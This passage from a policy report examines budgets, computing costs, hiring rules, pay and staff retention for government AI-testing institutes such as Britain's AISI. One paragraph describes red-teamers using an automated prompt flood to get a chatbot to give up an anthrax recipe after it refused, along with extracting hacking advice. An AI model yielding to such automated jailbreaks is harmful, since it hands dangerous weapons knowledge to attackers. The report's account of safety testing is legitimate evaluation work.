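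| Contracting (10% of staff costs and overhead) | 7.1 | |
| Computing (8% of staff costs and overhead) | 5.7 | |
| **Total** | **84** | **184** |

The inferred staff numbers for the four areas of work are almost exactly whole numbers, totalling 148, so they are probably close to what IFP assumed. The number of support staff is less certain. IFP says it allowed one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which would mean 15 to 25 people and a total budget of $74 million to $79 million. It describes $84 million as an upper figure, which suggests that a fully equipped centre would have about 160 to 185 people.

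With everything included, each post costs about $456,000. At that rate, the minimal $26 million centre would employ about 57 people. The current $10 million would pay for about 22, and the $15 million of the loan years for about 33.

NIST's own request would add 34 posts to the US centre, 29 of them technical. If the existing $11 million base pays for about 24 people, the enlarged centre would have 58, nearly the same number as IFP's minimal version. The new staff would include five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. None of the job titles is for a biologist, though the request includes testing for biological threats.

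NIST expects lower pay per person than IFP does, and higher spending on everything else. The technical salaries in its request are $143,913 or $169,279. Pay and benefits account for only about $5 million of the $16 million increase in the first year, partly because NIST assumes that new staff will arrive gradually. Research contracts account for $3 million, and equipment and communications for nearly $2 million each. If all 34 posts were filled for a full year and other spending stayed the same, the cost would be roughly $520,000 per post. That figure probably includes some one-off equipment purchases, but it gives no reason to think IFP's cost per post is too high.

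AISI's budget also suggests that IFP's estimate may be low. AISI spends about as much as IFP's fully equipped centre would, but it has a little over 100 technical staff, while IFP's budget would cover 148 people, not counting support staff. AISI's grants explain some of the difference. But AISI has priority access to Britain's national computing programme, so its budget may leave out some computing that an American centre would have to buy.

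IFP wants Congress to give the centre more money, but one of its comparisons seems exaggerated. It says the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. British public spending is roughly £1.3 trillion a year and American federal spending roughly $7 trillion, so AISI's share would translate to about $320 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending.

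The number of posts is harder to check than the cost of each one. IFP consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its estimates with staffing at similar bodies. The people it consulted know the work, but many would also benefit from a larger field. IFP doesn't show, for example, that 70 people would produce much better tests than 40.

### If pay or computing costs more

IFP uses the same salary for everyone, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior technical staff. Suppose a fifth of the 184 people, or 37, are senior and the centre has to pay them double. If only their salaries rise, the budget grows by about $7 million, or 9%, to $91 million. If benefits, overhead and the other costs calculated as percentages rise in proportion, it grows by 20%, to $101 million. The true figure would probably be nearer the lower end, because costs such as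 office space don't rise with salary.

Computing could cost much more than IFP's 8%, which gives the fully equipped centre about $5.7 million a year. The centre's total would be $107 million if computing cost 40% of staff and overhead, and about $150 million if it cost as much as both together.

Computing costs depend on how thoroughly the centre tests. Suppose the US centre had 50 tasks as long as AISI's simulated network attack, allowed 100 million tokens per attempt as AISI did, and ran each task ten times. That would use 50 billion tokens per model. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, testing one model would cost $500,000, and testing 20 models a year would cost $10 million. The fully equipped centre's computing budget would cover 11 models, while the minimal centre's budget of about $1.8 million would cover three.

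A developer might let the centre use some of its models for free, which would remove most of this cost for those models. The centre would still have to pay to run models with public weights, including the Chinese ones it is supposed to assess.

IFP may also be too optimistic about how much work tests will need after the first few years. It expects most of the early technical work to go into building tests that can then run for many years before they need major updates, freeing staff for other jobs. Recent experience with hacking tests suggests otherwise. The US centre was using Cybench in late 2024, and by April 2026 a model could sometimes take over the much harder simulated network that AISI had moved to. If tests become too easy this quickly, the 70 people building them will have to keep replacing them instead of moving to other jobs.

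### Making a small team go further

Testers can save work by sharing software. AISI's Inspect is a free, open-source program for running evaluations. A tester supplies a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should approach them, and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect sends the tasks to the model, runs the model's commands inside a sealed-off computer, and records each step so that staff can read it later. Once someone has written a test, another institute can run it on a different model by changing a setting instead of rebuilding the test.

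Inspect should save the most staff time on engineering like the US centre's work for the o1 test, when staff built their own agent and repaired faulty problems. It saves less on interpretation, because testers still have to work out why a model failed or whether it cheated. DSIT calls Inspect an international reference point for AI evaluations, which suggests that other testers find it useful, but its report includes no estimate of the staff time saved.

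Institutes can also divide the tests among themselves, as the international network did in its 2025 exercise on AI agents. In principle, this lets a small institute become expert in one subject and use other countries' work on the rest. But when AISI and the US centre tested o1 together, each ran its own tests in all three subjects. Two sets of results are more reliable than one, but they take about twice the work. Governments also can't easily share tests that draw on secret information. So joint testing probably does more to improve the results than to reduce the number of people needed.

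The evidence for automation is better, though it comes from individual cases. The Star's article describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a full recipe. Four people could not have sent that many prompts by hand in a reasonable time. AISI's attack team also got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But neither example includes a comparison with a team working without automation, so they don't show how many staff automation replaces.

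Automated tests also produce more material for people to check. IFP notes that evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it reached an answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. A team that runs more tests than it can review may learn little from the extra ones.

Borrowing specialists works well for skills an evaluator needs only occasionally. IFP expects the US centre to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories. If the centre needed five weapons scientists for one month a year each, hiring them permanently would cost about $2.3 million a year at IFP's rates, for a total of five months' work. AISI gets some of its staff from British intelligence agencies, and American security agencies supplied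 experts for the o1 test.

Some American agencies lend staff without charge. This helps the US centre's budget, but the lending agency still pays the salaries and loses the staff's time, so the government saves less than it seems. The lender can also recall its experts when it needs them, most likely during an emergency that affects both agencies. IFP recommends staff loans and payments from other agencies for tests only as stopgaps, and says they would not be enough to run even the minimal version of the centre.

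## What brings scarce technical specialists into government?

An AI specialist considering a government job usually faces lower pay than an AI company offers, a longer wait for an answer, and a selection process that may not recognise technical skill. AISI has found ways around the last two and narrowed the pay gap without closing it. American agencies have had similar hiring freedoms, some of them for a decade, but have mostly hired fewer people than they planned.

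These obstacles need different remedies. A higher salary doesn't help an agency whose recruiters can't tell a good machine-learning engineer from a bad one. Even with a well-designed test, an agency can lose the best candidate to another job if its offer arrives too late.

### What AISI can pay

The British civil service sets pay by grade, with a separate framework for digital and data specialists. That framework doesn't cover research posts at the AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute pays an ordinary civil service base salary plus a "technical allowance" that can be nearly as large. *Misuse Red Team*, an AISI job advertisement that closed in September 2026, sought people to attack models' safeguards and lists five levels. The pension column uses the advertised employer contribution of 28.97% of base salary.

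| Level | Base | Technical allowance | Salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

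A recruit at the bottom of level 3 earns a salary of £65,000, made up of a £39,850 base and a £25,150 allowance. AISI also pays £11,545 into the recruit's pension, for a total of £76,545. That contribution is calculated on the base alone. At the same rate, an official with an ordinary £65,000 salary would receive a pension contribution of £18,831, about £7,300 a year more.

Senior staff lose more in pension contributions because more of their salary is allowance, which doesn't count toward the pension. At level 7 the allowance is almost half the salary, so the pension contribution is worth 15% of salary instead of 29%. A promotion from level 6 to level 7 adds nothing to the pension because the base salary is the same. But the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* explains to applicants that the allowance is ordinary pay they can spend as they like. The allowance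 also lets the institute pay specialists much more without raising the pay of everyone else in their grade.

AI developers pay far more than government. In 2025, Anthropic's advertisements for research engineers in San Francisco typically started around $300,000 in base salary, excluding any equity. AISI's highest advertised salary is about $193,000 at recent exchange rates, more than a third less. No public pay scale could match what the most sought-after researchers are offered. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. These figures are more than a year old, and San Francisco pays better than London, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

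AISI's top salary is close to the $195,200 ceiling of the ordinary federal pay scale. Technical salaries are generally lower in London than in the US, so the same salary probably attracts more people there. Even so, the comparison suggests that the US centre could hire some good specialists at ordinary federal rates if it had the budget for more posts. IFP thinks the centre would have to pay above the ceiling only for senior researchers and team leaders.

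AISI's job advertisements emphasize things a developer can't easily match. Staff work on unreleased models from several competing companies, can publish, and aren't expected to do research that helps sell a product. They also deal directly with the prime minister's office. These attractions depend on developers' cooperation. Researchers who want to test unreleased models would have less reason to join AISI if more companies withheld them, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

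### Making an offer before someone else does

By law, British departments must appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, can exempt an appointment from that rule if the needs of the civil service justify it. Departments can make some temporary appointments this way on their own authority. But according to the Commission's *Exceptions*, the Commission must approve such an appointment in advance if the salary reaches the minimum for pay band 2, the level of a government director. The approval requirement depends on salary as well as rank, so it can apply to a well-paid research engineer who manages nobody.

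In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission that recruitment was too slow. According to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the people AISI wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. AISI argued that it had to set up its team urgently and couldn't find the necessary skills elsewhere in government.

The two bodies then piloted "class approvals", in which the commission agrees to a set number of appointments of a certain type before the department knows who the candidates will be. When AISI finds someone who meets the conditions, it can make an offer without sending the commission a separate case.

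The conditions limit the kinds of role AISI can fill and require it to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI must also report regularly on whom it has appointed. The commission first allowed a small number of appointments, raised the limit once it was satisfied with AISI's reporting, and has since offered the arrangement to other organisations.

The commission also publishes the senior appointments, unless there is a reason to keep a name confidential. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 people across government, with notification dates from April to October 2025. Fifteen went to AISI, including its heads of testing and alignment, several research and software engineers, and its chief information security officer. They were the only direct temporary appointments on the list,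 and the other 18 people were on loan from outside employers such as law firms and universities.

All 15 AISI appointments were for 24 months. To keep someone permanently, a department must use a fair, merit-based process that the commission has approved. So AISI recruits faster partly by postponing some of the normal checks. The recruits also accept less job security, which may affect how long they stay.

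Class approvals also weaken a protection against favouritism. The Civil Service Commission reviewed departments' use of exceptions after a controversy over appointments in summer 2024. It was largely satisfied, but found that departments occasionally hadn't justified an appointment or its length. It told them to explain how they had found each person and to consider conflicts of interest properly, which is a concern for an institute that hires from the companies it tests. In the year to March 2025 the commission received 126 requests for new exceptional appointments at the senior level and refused none, approving 114 in full and 12 in part. The totals don't show whether departments brought only good cases or the commission was lenient.

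Neither AISI nor the commission has published figures on how long AISI's hiring now takes. The Misuse Red Team advertisement lists up to six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders, which would be hard to finish in a week.

Security vetting can take even longer. AISI can sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality, and some roles need no special clearance. But the two lower levels of national security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who has just moved from California might start work quickly but be unable to see the classified information behind some tests.

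### Judging who is good

Candidates for AISI's technical jobs submit a CV and a short statement, then take one or two skills tests, such as a take-home coding exercise, and two to four interviews. In its advertisement for red-team researchers, AISI asks for hands-on research experience with large language models and well-documented code. Even in non-technical interviews, candidates don't have to answer by describing a situation, their task, the action they took and the result. That format is common in the civil service and favours people who have practised it.

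The best evidence that the way governments assess applicants affects hiring comes from the United States. Applicants for federal jobs have often rated their own skills in a questionnaire, and human resources staff with no technical background have used the answers and long CVs to decide who was qualified. This system favors applicants who exaggerate. Managers then receive a list of supposedly qualified people, find nobody they want, and hire no one.

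In 2019 the US Digital Service, a White House team of technologists, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, tried a different way of hiring at two departments. Specialists in the relevant field first agreed on what a new employee had to be able to do from the first day. They then read a few pages of each CV and interviewed the promising applicants by telephone. Those who passed were tested on deeper knowledge in a second interview. Human resources staff declared applicants qualified and applied the legal preference for military veterans only after the second interview.

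The U.S. Digital Service (2019) compared the results with earlier hiring at the same departments.

| | Applicants judged qualified | Number on the list | Number managers selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health department, earlier hiring | 51% | 124 | 3 |
| Health department, pilot | 22% | 36 | 7 |
| Interior department, earlier hiring | 95% | 73 | 0 |
| Interior department, pilot | 11% | 25 | 13 |

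Managers also chose faster, making their first selections 11 to 16 days after receiving the list, compared with a government average of 37 days to make a selection.

The comparison isn't an experiment. The Interior department's earlier figures come from a single round of hiring, the departments had agreed to take part, and the Digital Service was evaluating its own idea. But managers went from choosing none of 73 people to choosing 13 of 25, a change too large for chance alone to explain. The pilots didn't require a change in law, because agencies were already allowed to use experts in this way, though many didn't know it.

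The method takes a lot of experts' time. A group of eight to ten experts could not keep up with more than 100 to 200 applications, so both departments closed their advertisements on the day they reached 100. The advertisements stayed open for only two days, which favoured people who had heard about them in advance. The Health department took three and a half months to get from advertisement to list. Two other agencies later cut that to about five and a half weeks by using better software and written tests.

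The U.S. Digital Service's *Results* reports that experts assessed 6,450 applicants across 17 rounds of hiring and passed 933. Managers made 406 selections, and 274 people accepted. For one group of 62 data-science vacancies, managers made 105 selections from the 107 people who had passed, but only 50 accepted. Several agencies shared the list of those 107, so more than one may have selected the same person. Good data scientists may also have had better offers, in which case the expert assessments identified the right people but did not persuade them to join.

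A small evaluator would struggle to hire this way alone. The US centre can afford only about 22 people, and assigning eight of them to interviews would stop much of its testing. It could share a round of hiring with other agencies that need the same skills, as the Digital Service recommends for offices with few experts or vacancies. A new institute with no specialists would have to borrow some before it could assess its first applicants.

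### American exemptions and how agencies used them

The United States has several ways around its ordinary hiring rules. The table gives the ones most relevant to the US centre.

| Route | What it permits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | An agency can skip the formal rating and ranking of applicants for listed jobs, including computer scientists and data scientists | Doesn't raise the pay ceiling |
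| Temporary excepted service for AI | An agency can change the required qualifications and hire people for up to four years | OPM created it to carry out an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025 |
| Senior scientific and senior-level posts | An agency can pay above the ordinary federal scale | The 2025 maximum was $225,700, only 16% more |
| Loans from universities and some nonprofits | A specialist works for the agency while staying on the home employer's payroll, which can mean pay above federal limits | Two years, extendable to four; companies can't lend staff this way |

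None of these routes removes all three obstacles. Direct hire speeds up the process but doesn't raise pay. Senior scientific posts raise pay by only about $30,000, a small part of the gap with industry. A professor on loan keeps a university salary and a job to go back to, so loans can attract people who would never apply for a federal post. But someone at an AI company can't use this route without first leaving the company.

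Agencies don't always use the hiring exemptions they have. In the months after OPM authorised direct hire for AI jobs, only about 30% of federal advertisements for these jobs used it, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024).

The Department of Homeland Security hired slowly even with a separate personnel system for cybersecurity staff, which Congress let it build in 2014. Federal News Network describes this Cybersecurity Talent Management System as exempt from many of the government's usual rules on competitive hiring and pay. The department took seven years to design the system and launched it in November 2021. Government Executive's *After 7 Years, DHS's New Cyber Talent System Boasts Just One Hire* (2022) reported that the department had hired one person through it six months after the launch.

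Hiring through the system improved after that, but never reached the department's targets. The department had hoped to make 150 offers in the first fiscal year and hired 21 people. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the chief information officer's staff were the first in the department to use the system. Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023) reported that CISA had about 80 employees hired through it by April 2023. CISA had hired 516 people in the previous year, mostly by other routes. About a year later, ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program* reported that the department had made 345 offers through the system and had 189 employees hired through it.

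The department's inspector general later found that the system had produced only several hundred hires since its launch, against an estimate of 2,000. The inspector general blamed the department's wider difficulty hiring cyber and AI specialists on inconsistent practices across its agencies, higher private-sector pay and complicated security clearances, according to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*. An exemption from civil service pay rules doesn't remove any of these obstacles. The department still needs money to pay competitive salaries, and its recruits still need clearances.

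AISI's experience looks better than Homeland Security's, though its task was easier. It needed about a hundred technical staff in one organisation, while Homeland Security wanted thousands across agencies with different habits. AISI also worked within existing law, starting with a few approvals and asking for more, whereas Homeland Security designed a complete personnel system before hiring anyone. This difference in approach may partly explain why AISI moved faster, but two cases are too few to tell how much.

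American departments have collected little evidence about which of their remedies for staff shortages work. A January 2025 report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined how five departments were dealing with shortages of cybersecurity staff. All five cited higher private-sector pay as a problem, and between them they had tried cash awards, special salary rates, student loan repayments and wider advertising. None had evaluated whether its measures were effective. One of the five, the Commerce Department, which is the US centre's parent, said it monitored its results but gave the auditors no evidence of this.

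### The federal AI hiring drive and its successors

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a government-wide drive to hire AI staff. Two fellowship programmes received more than 2,500 applications for AI-related roles in two weeks, and applications to the main federal technology programmes rose by an average of 288% in the first month. By the end of March 2024 the government had hired at least 172 people, more than 150 of them directly through agencies and the rest through the fellowship programmes and the Digital Service.

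Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* reported that the hiring drive had brought in more than 200 people by the middle of the year, against a goal of 500 by September 2025. The task force counted "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which included lawyers, programme managers and recruiters, so the total doesn't show how many of them could test a frontier model. Agencies supplied the figures themselves and said they needed more than 350 people beyond those they planned to hire. The task force also acknowledged that the government could not match private pay for technical jobs.

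The Trump administration's main programme is the US Tech Force, which places engineers in federal agencies for two years. By November 2026 it had about 500 engineers, roughly half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reported that Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), said the programme was going really well and plans versions for particular departments.

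The programme mainly recruits young technologists, which fits OPM's wider policy. In August, OPM set a goal that at least a third of the people agencies hire from outside government should be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). Young engineers could be useful to the US centre because much of its work is building and repairing test software. But they are less likely to know which dangerous ability to test for or how to interpret a surprising result. The research scientists and hacking specialists the centre wants to hire usually have years of experience.

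Short postings may also make recruiting easier, because an engineer can try government without giving up a career in industry. But an agency has to find replacements every two years unless it can keep its good engineers. The older US Digital Corps offered a path from a two-year fellowship to a permanent federal job. Newhouse (2026) reported in November, in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, that a House bill would give fellows a faster path to permanent posts.

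### Does higher pay attract the wrong people?

Some economists and officials worry that higher pay attracts people who care about the money and deters those who care about the work. If so, a government that narrowed the pay gap might hire staff who are more skilled but less committed to serving the public. Three field experiments have tested versions of this idea, and their results partly conflict.

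Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican government programme that was recruiting development workers for some of the country's poorest municipalities. They randomly assigned each of 106 recruitment sites to advertise a monthly wage of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos. Applicants took intelligence and personality tests and answered a questionnaire about their commitment to public service. The researchers also randomly chose which suitable applicants received job offers.

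The higher wage attracted applicants who scored better on the intelligence test and had earned more in their previous jobs. Their commitment to public service was no lower, and on some measures it was higher. A third more pay also raised the share of chosen candidates who filled a post by about 15 percentage points. The researchers estimated that each 1% increase in pay raised the number of people willing to take the job by about 2%. Candidates were less willing to go to distant or badly off municipalities, but higher pay partly made up for that.

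In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) tested career prospects instead of pay. They studied the Zambian government's first recruitment of a new kind of community health worker, across 48 districts. Posters in half the districts, chosen at random, emphasised the chance of promotion to more senior health jobs, while posters in the other half emphasised service to the community. The job, the pay and the real prospects were the same everywhere, and all recruits learned about those prospects in training, so any later difference in their work came from who had applied and been chosen.

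The career posters attracted some less public-spirited applicants, but these were mostly less able, and the selection panels rarely hired them. The most able applicants were as public-spirited as those in the other districts. The health workers recruited through career posters made 29% more household visits than the others, and the share of underweight young children was about 25% lower in the areas they served than in the areas the others served.

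Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found more reason to worry about advertising high pay. The charity BRAC was recruiting village health promoters in Uganda, a new role whose earnings varied from person to person. Deserranno told people in some villages the lowest earnings they might expect, in others the average, and in others the highest. All the statements were true, and the actual terms didn't change. Higher advertised earnings attracted more applicants and made posts easier to fill. But people also took the higher figure as a sign that the job did less good for the community, which discouraged the most generous from applying. Deserranno measured generosity partly by whether people gave money away. Discouraging these applicants hurt the charity, because the most generous recruits stayed longer and performed better.

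The studies may disagree partly because they measured motivation differently. In Mexico, applicants answered questions about public service during a selection exam, when they had an obvious reason to seem dedicated. Dedication is harder to fake when it means giving away real money. Prior knowledge of the job may also explain some of the disagreement. The Ugandan villagers had never seen the job before and used the pay to guess what it was for.

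The Zambian results suggest that the selection process matters as much as the advertisement. Promises of advancement attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but the people hired were no less public-spirited, because the panels chose well from a large pool. A government hiring a senior specialist in, say, detecting deception by AI models might have only two or three suitable applicants, which would give it less chance to select for public spirit.

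None of these jobs is much like AI research. The Mexican trial raised pay by a third for workers whose alternatives were modest. A similar rise at AISI would take its top salary to about £193,000, or $257,000, still below what Anthropic was offering new research engineers in San Francisco in 2025. The extra money would probably persuade some people who already wanted the job but couldn't afford the pay cut. It would be less likely to attract people who choose jobs mainly by salary, so the fear that they would fill the institute seems exaggerated.

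AI specialists also know more about the work than the Ugandan applicants did, so they are unlikely to conclude from a £145,000 salary that testing models for dangerous abilities doesn't help the public. But they have more ways to act on their principles. A researcher worried about AI can join a nonprofit such as METR or a developer's safety team, and may think those jobs do more good than a government one. Such a researcher may care more about whether the government acts on its test results than about another £20,000.

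AISI's advertisement begins with the influence its staff have over how governments and companies handle AI, and gives the salary near the end. This is roughly consistent with the Zambian and Ugandan results, which support offering prospects that attract able people without letting the pay make the job seem to be about money. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI specialists, so it isn't clear how many of AISI's recruits came for the mission and would have accepted lower pay.

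## What makes specialists stay or leave?

Hiring a specialist helps a government evaluator only if that person stays long enough to learn the job. A new recruit may know how to attack a language model, but not which threats worry the intelligence agencies, how last year's models did on a particular test, or which of its tasks are faulty. Most of that knowledge is of little use to another employer, so it isn't obvious why anyone on a government salary would work hard to acquire it.

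### Expertise in exchange for influence

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) offers an answer using a mathematical model of a legislature and one official over two periods. In each period, the legislature sets the official's discretion, or how far the official may move policy from a default. A random event then affects the outcome. An official who has put in the effort to become an expert sees the event before choosing a policy and can correct for it, while a non-expert has to guess. After the first period, the official decides whether to stay or take a job that pays more. An official who wants to stay may still lose the post, and the chance of keeping it represents job security.

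Some officials care about policy ("zealots") and others care only about pay ("slackers"). The legislature can't tell them apart, and it can't pay extra for expertise. Officials who are given discretion use it partly to pull policy towards their own preferences. The legislature accepts this from an expert, who can correct for events it didn't foresee, but it gives no discretion to someone it knows to be uninformed, since it could guess just as well itself.

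Slackers leave after the first period for the higher pay, so they never bother to become experts. A zealot becomes one if

A + q × (B − G) ≥ C

where C is the cost of acquiring the expertise and A is the policy benefit of using it in the first period. The chance of keeping the job is q. B is the benefit of making the second period's decisions oneself, with more discretion, instead of leaving them to a replacement, and G is the pay given up by staying. Gailmard and Patty assume that A is smaller than C, so nobody becomes an expert for the sake of one period. Future influence has to make up the difference.

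Suppose expertise costs 50 units and brings a benefit of 30 units in the first period. The table shows how the decision changes with the other three numbers, which are made up for illustration.

| Situation | Influence later (B) | Chance of keeping the job (q) | Pay given up (G) | Total benefit | Worth a cost of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure job with a say in decisions | 60 | 90% | 20 | 66 | Yes |
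| Insecure job | 60 | 40% | 20 | 46 | No |
| Less say in decisions | 35 | 90% | 20 | 43.5 | No |
| Better offers elsewhere | 60 | 90% | 45 | 43.5 | No |

If the government withdraws discretion, newcomers respond first. When B falls to 35, an official who is already an expert still stays, because 35 is more than the 20 given up in pay and the official has already learned the job. A newcomer with the same prospects won't make the effort to learn it. An agency that loses influence may therefore keep its experienced staff for some time while their successors stop acquiring expertise. Once B falls below 20, the experienced staff leave too. The legislature then has no experts to trust with discretion and no reason to offer any, which Gailmard and Patty call a "regime of clerkship".

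In the model, only people with strong views about policy become experts, so the government can't have expert staff who are indifferent to it. The model also implies that zealots have less reason to stay when there are many of them, because each can rely on the others to do the work. For example, a safety researcher at AISI who thinks a successor would do the job equally well has less reason to turn down a developer's offer.

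### When the skills are worth more outside

Gailmard and Patty study expertise that loses at least part of its value when an official leaves. They say the wider job market already rewards people for acquiring portable skills. Their results also require that expertise not raise an official's outside pay so much that slackers want to acquire it too.

Much of what an AI evaluator learns in two years of building agents, attacking safeguards and reading transcripts is also valuable to developers. This gives even people with no interest in policy a reason to learn, so the government gets skilled work without offering them influence over policy in return. But the same skills raise the pay they give up by staying, so people who came to learn will tend to leave once they have learned.

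The model better fits other parts of the job, such as knowing the history of a test, the details of a classified threat or how ministers reach decisions, because this knowledge is much less useful at a company. The government still has to offer job security and a say in the work to get people to learn these things. For a tester, having a say mostly means choosing what to test, publishing the results and seeing someone act on them, since neither AISI nor the US centre decides whether a developer may release an AI model.

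### Who leaves after an election

A change of president gives a rough test of the theory, because new political appointees often take decisions away from officials who worked closely with the previous administration. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2021) compares departure rates across the years of a presidency, using the career records of more than three million federal employees from 1988 to 2011. It adjusts for age, length of service, occupation, agency and local unemployment. The data exclude the military departments and some sensitive jobs.

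In the 2019 draft of the study, Bolton and colleagues estimated that 7.7% of senior career executives left in an ordinary year and 9.3% in a president's first year, a difference of about 110 departures in a group of 7,000. The increase was larger when a Republican president took over an agency whose mission experts rated as liberal, or a Democrat took over one rated as conservative. They estimated that about 20% of senior executives would leave an agency over three years if no new president took office and the sitting president shared the agency's outlook and made it a high priority. About 26% would leave if a new president took office who opposed the agency's outlook and made it a low priority.

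Elections made little difference to departures below the top level. Among staff in grades 13 to 15, the upper part of the ordinary pay scale, the departure rate fell by 0.4 percentage points in a president's first year, from an average of 4.4%. Bolton and colleagues suggest that some of these people were waiting for the jobs their superiors had just left.

The theory predicts this pattern, since senior executives have the most influence to lose. The pattern is weaker evidence that losing influence made them leave, because the researchers didn't observe how much influence anyone had and rated the outlook of agencies rather than individuals. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) uses better data on individuals, matching personnel files from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations for almost two million federal employees. Overall exits didn't rise meaningfully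 around changes of president, though more senior career executives left in the last quarter of the Obama administration.

Most AI evaluators aren't senior executives. The technical salaries in NIST's budget request for the US centre match the bottom of grades 14 and 15 in Washington, so the centre's testers would belong to the group whose departures fell slightly. But few other federal employees in those grades have an employer across the country offering twice their salary. Changing jobs is hard for most people, which probably explains much of the stability in the data, but it is easier for an AI specialist.

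### Staying but working less well

A low departure rate can also hide a problem. Spenkuch and colleagues studied the work of officials who stayed under a president from the other party. They chose procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government, because their results are measurable. The data cover about 1.08 million contracts and more than 15,000 officers. The researchers compared each officer's contracts under different presidents to avoid mistaking differences between people for the effect of politics.

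The average contract cost 18.6% more than its original price. When the president belonged to the other party, officers' contracts overran by about one percentage point more, or roughly $100,000 on a $10 million contract. Almost all of the effect came from contracts above $25,000, where an officer's judgement and effort matter more. Officers had similar workloads and types of contract under both parties, so managers probably weren't giving them harder work. In surveys, federal employees reported making more effort and identifying more with their organisation's mission when their own party held the White House.

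This is a small loss for any one contract, but a retention figure wouldn't show it. Evaluation is vulnerable to the same problem because a manager can't easily tell how carefully someone has read hundreds of pages of transcripts. Party membership may matter less to a machine-learning researcher than the purpose of the work, but that purpose has arguably shifted too. Someone who joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 now works for a centre whose name includes "super intelligence" and doesn't mention safety.

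An experiment with public health workers in Pakistan suggests that employers can strengthen motivation, which Gailmard and Patty treat as something people either have or lack. For *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, Khan (2025) worked with the government in Haripur district, where these workers have secure jobs and flat pay. They are supposed to visit every household in their community each month, but nobody checks. Without any intervention, they reached only 35.3% of households.

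Khan randomly assigned the workers in 710 communities to different groups. Some attended three monthly sessions where they watched a video of the district health officer explaining the programme's mission, then discussed it and their own experiences. Others could earn a bonus of up to 2.9% of their monthly salary for visiting more homes. Another group got both. Every month, researchers surveyed ten randomly chosen households in each community to find out what the workers had done. The table gives the results from Khan's 2023 draft.

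| Group | Increase in households visited (percentage points) | Change in other tasks (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Mission sessions | 5.7 | 0.125 |
| Bonus | 9.7 | No discernible change |
| Both | 7.1 | 0.135 |

The bonus produced more visits, but only the groups with mission sessions got better at other tasks, such as checking on pregnant women and children. Those groups also had higher vaccination rates, while the bonus-only group didn't. Workers who received both treatments made fewer visits than those with the bonus alone, apparently because they spent more time on mothers' and children's health and went to homes farther away. A separate group received the skills training that accompanied the mission sessions but no discussion of the mission, and its visits didn't significantly improve.

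A bonus for each model tested might similarly lead an AI institute's staff to complete more tests but read the results less carefully. The findings on mission sessions are harder to apply to AI specialists. The health workers were neglecting a basic duty, whereas many AI specialists have already taken a pay cut because they believe in the work, so reminding them of its purpose may add little. Khan measured effort, so the experiment can't show whether the sessions would persuade anyone to turn down a better-paid job.

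### What sudden turnover costs

In Brazil, politicians have much more power to replace public employees than they do in Britain or the United States. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) studies what happened to schools when a new party took over a town hall. It compares towns where the ruling party narrowly lost with towns where it narrowly won. Chance largely decides such close elections, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be similar.

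In a 2018 draft covering the 2008 and 2012 elections, Akhtari and colleagues found that a change of party raised the replacement rate within a year by 28 percentage points for headteachers and 11 for teachers. Pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations, about a third of the gain from successful reforms such as smaller classes. Neither staffing nor scores changed in local schools that the town hall didn't run, which rules out most other explanations, such as a local recession. Education spending didn't fall either.

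The new headteachers had less experience and the new teachers had less education, but these differences explain only part of the fall in scores. Staff in the affected schools also reported less training and less collaboration. Some of the fall therefore seems to come from the disruption itself, so an agency's work could suffer even if each replacement were as good as the person who left.

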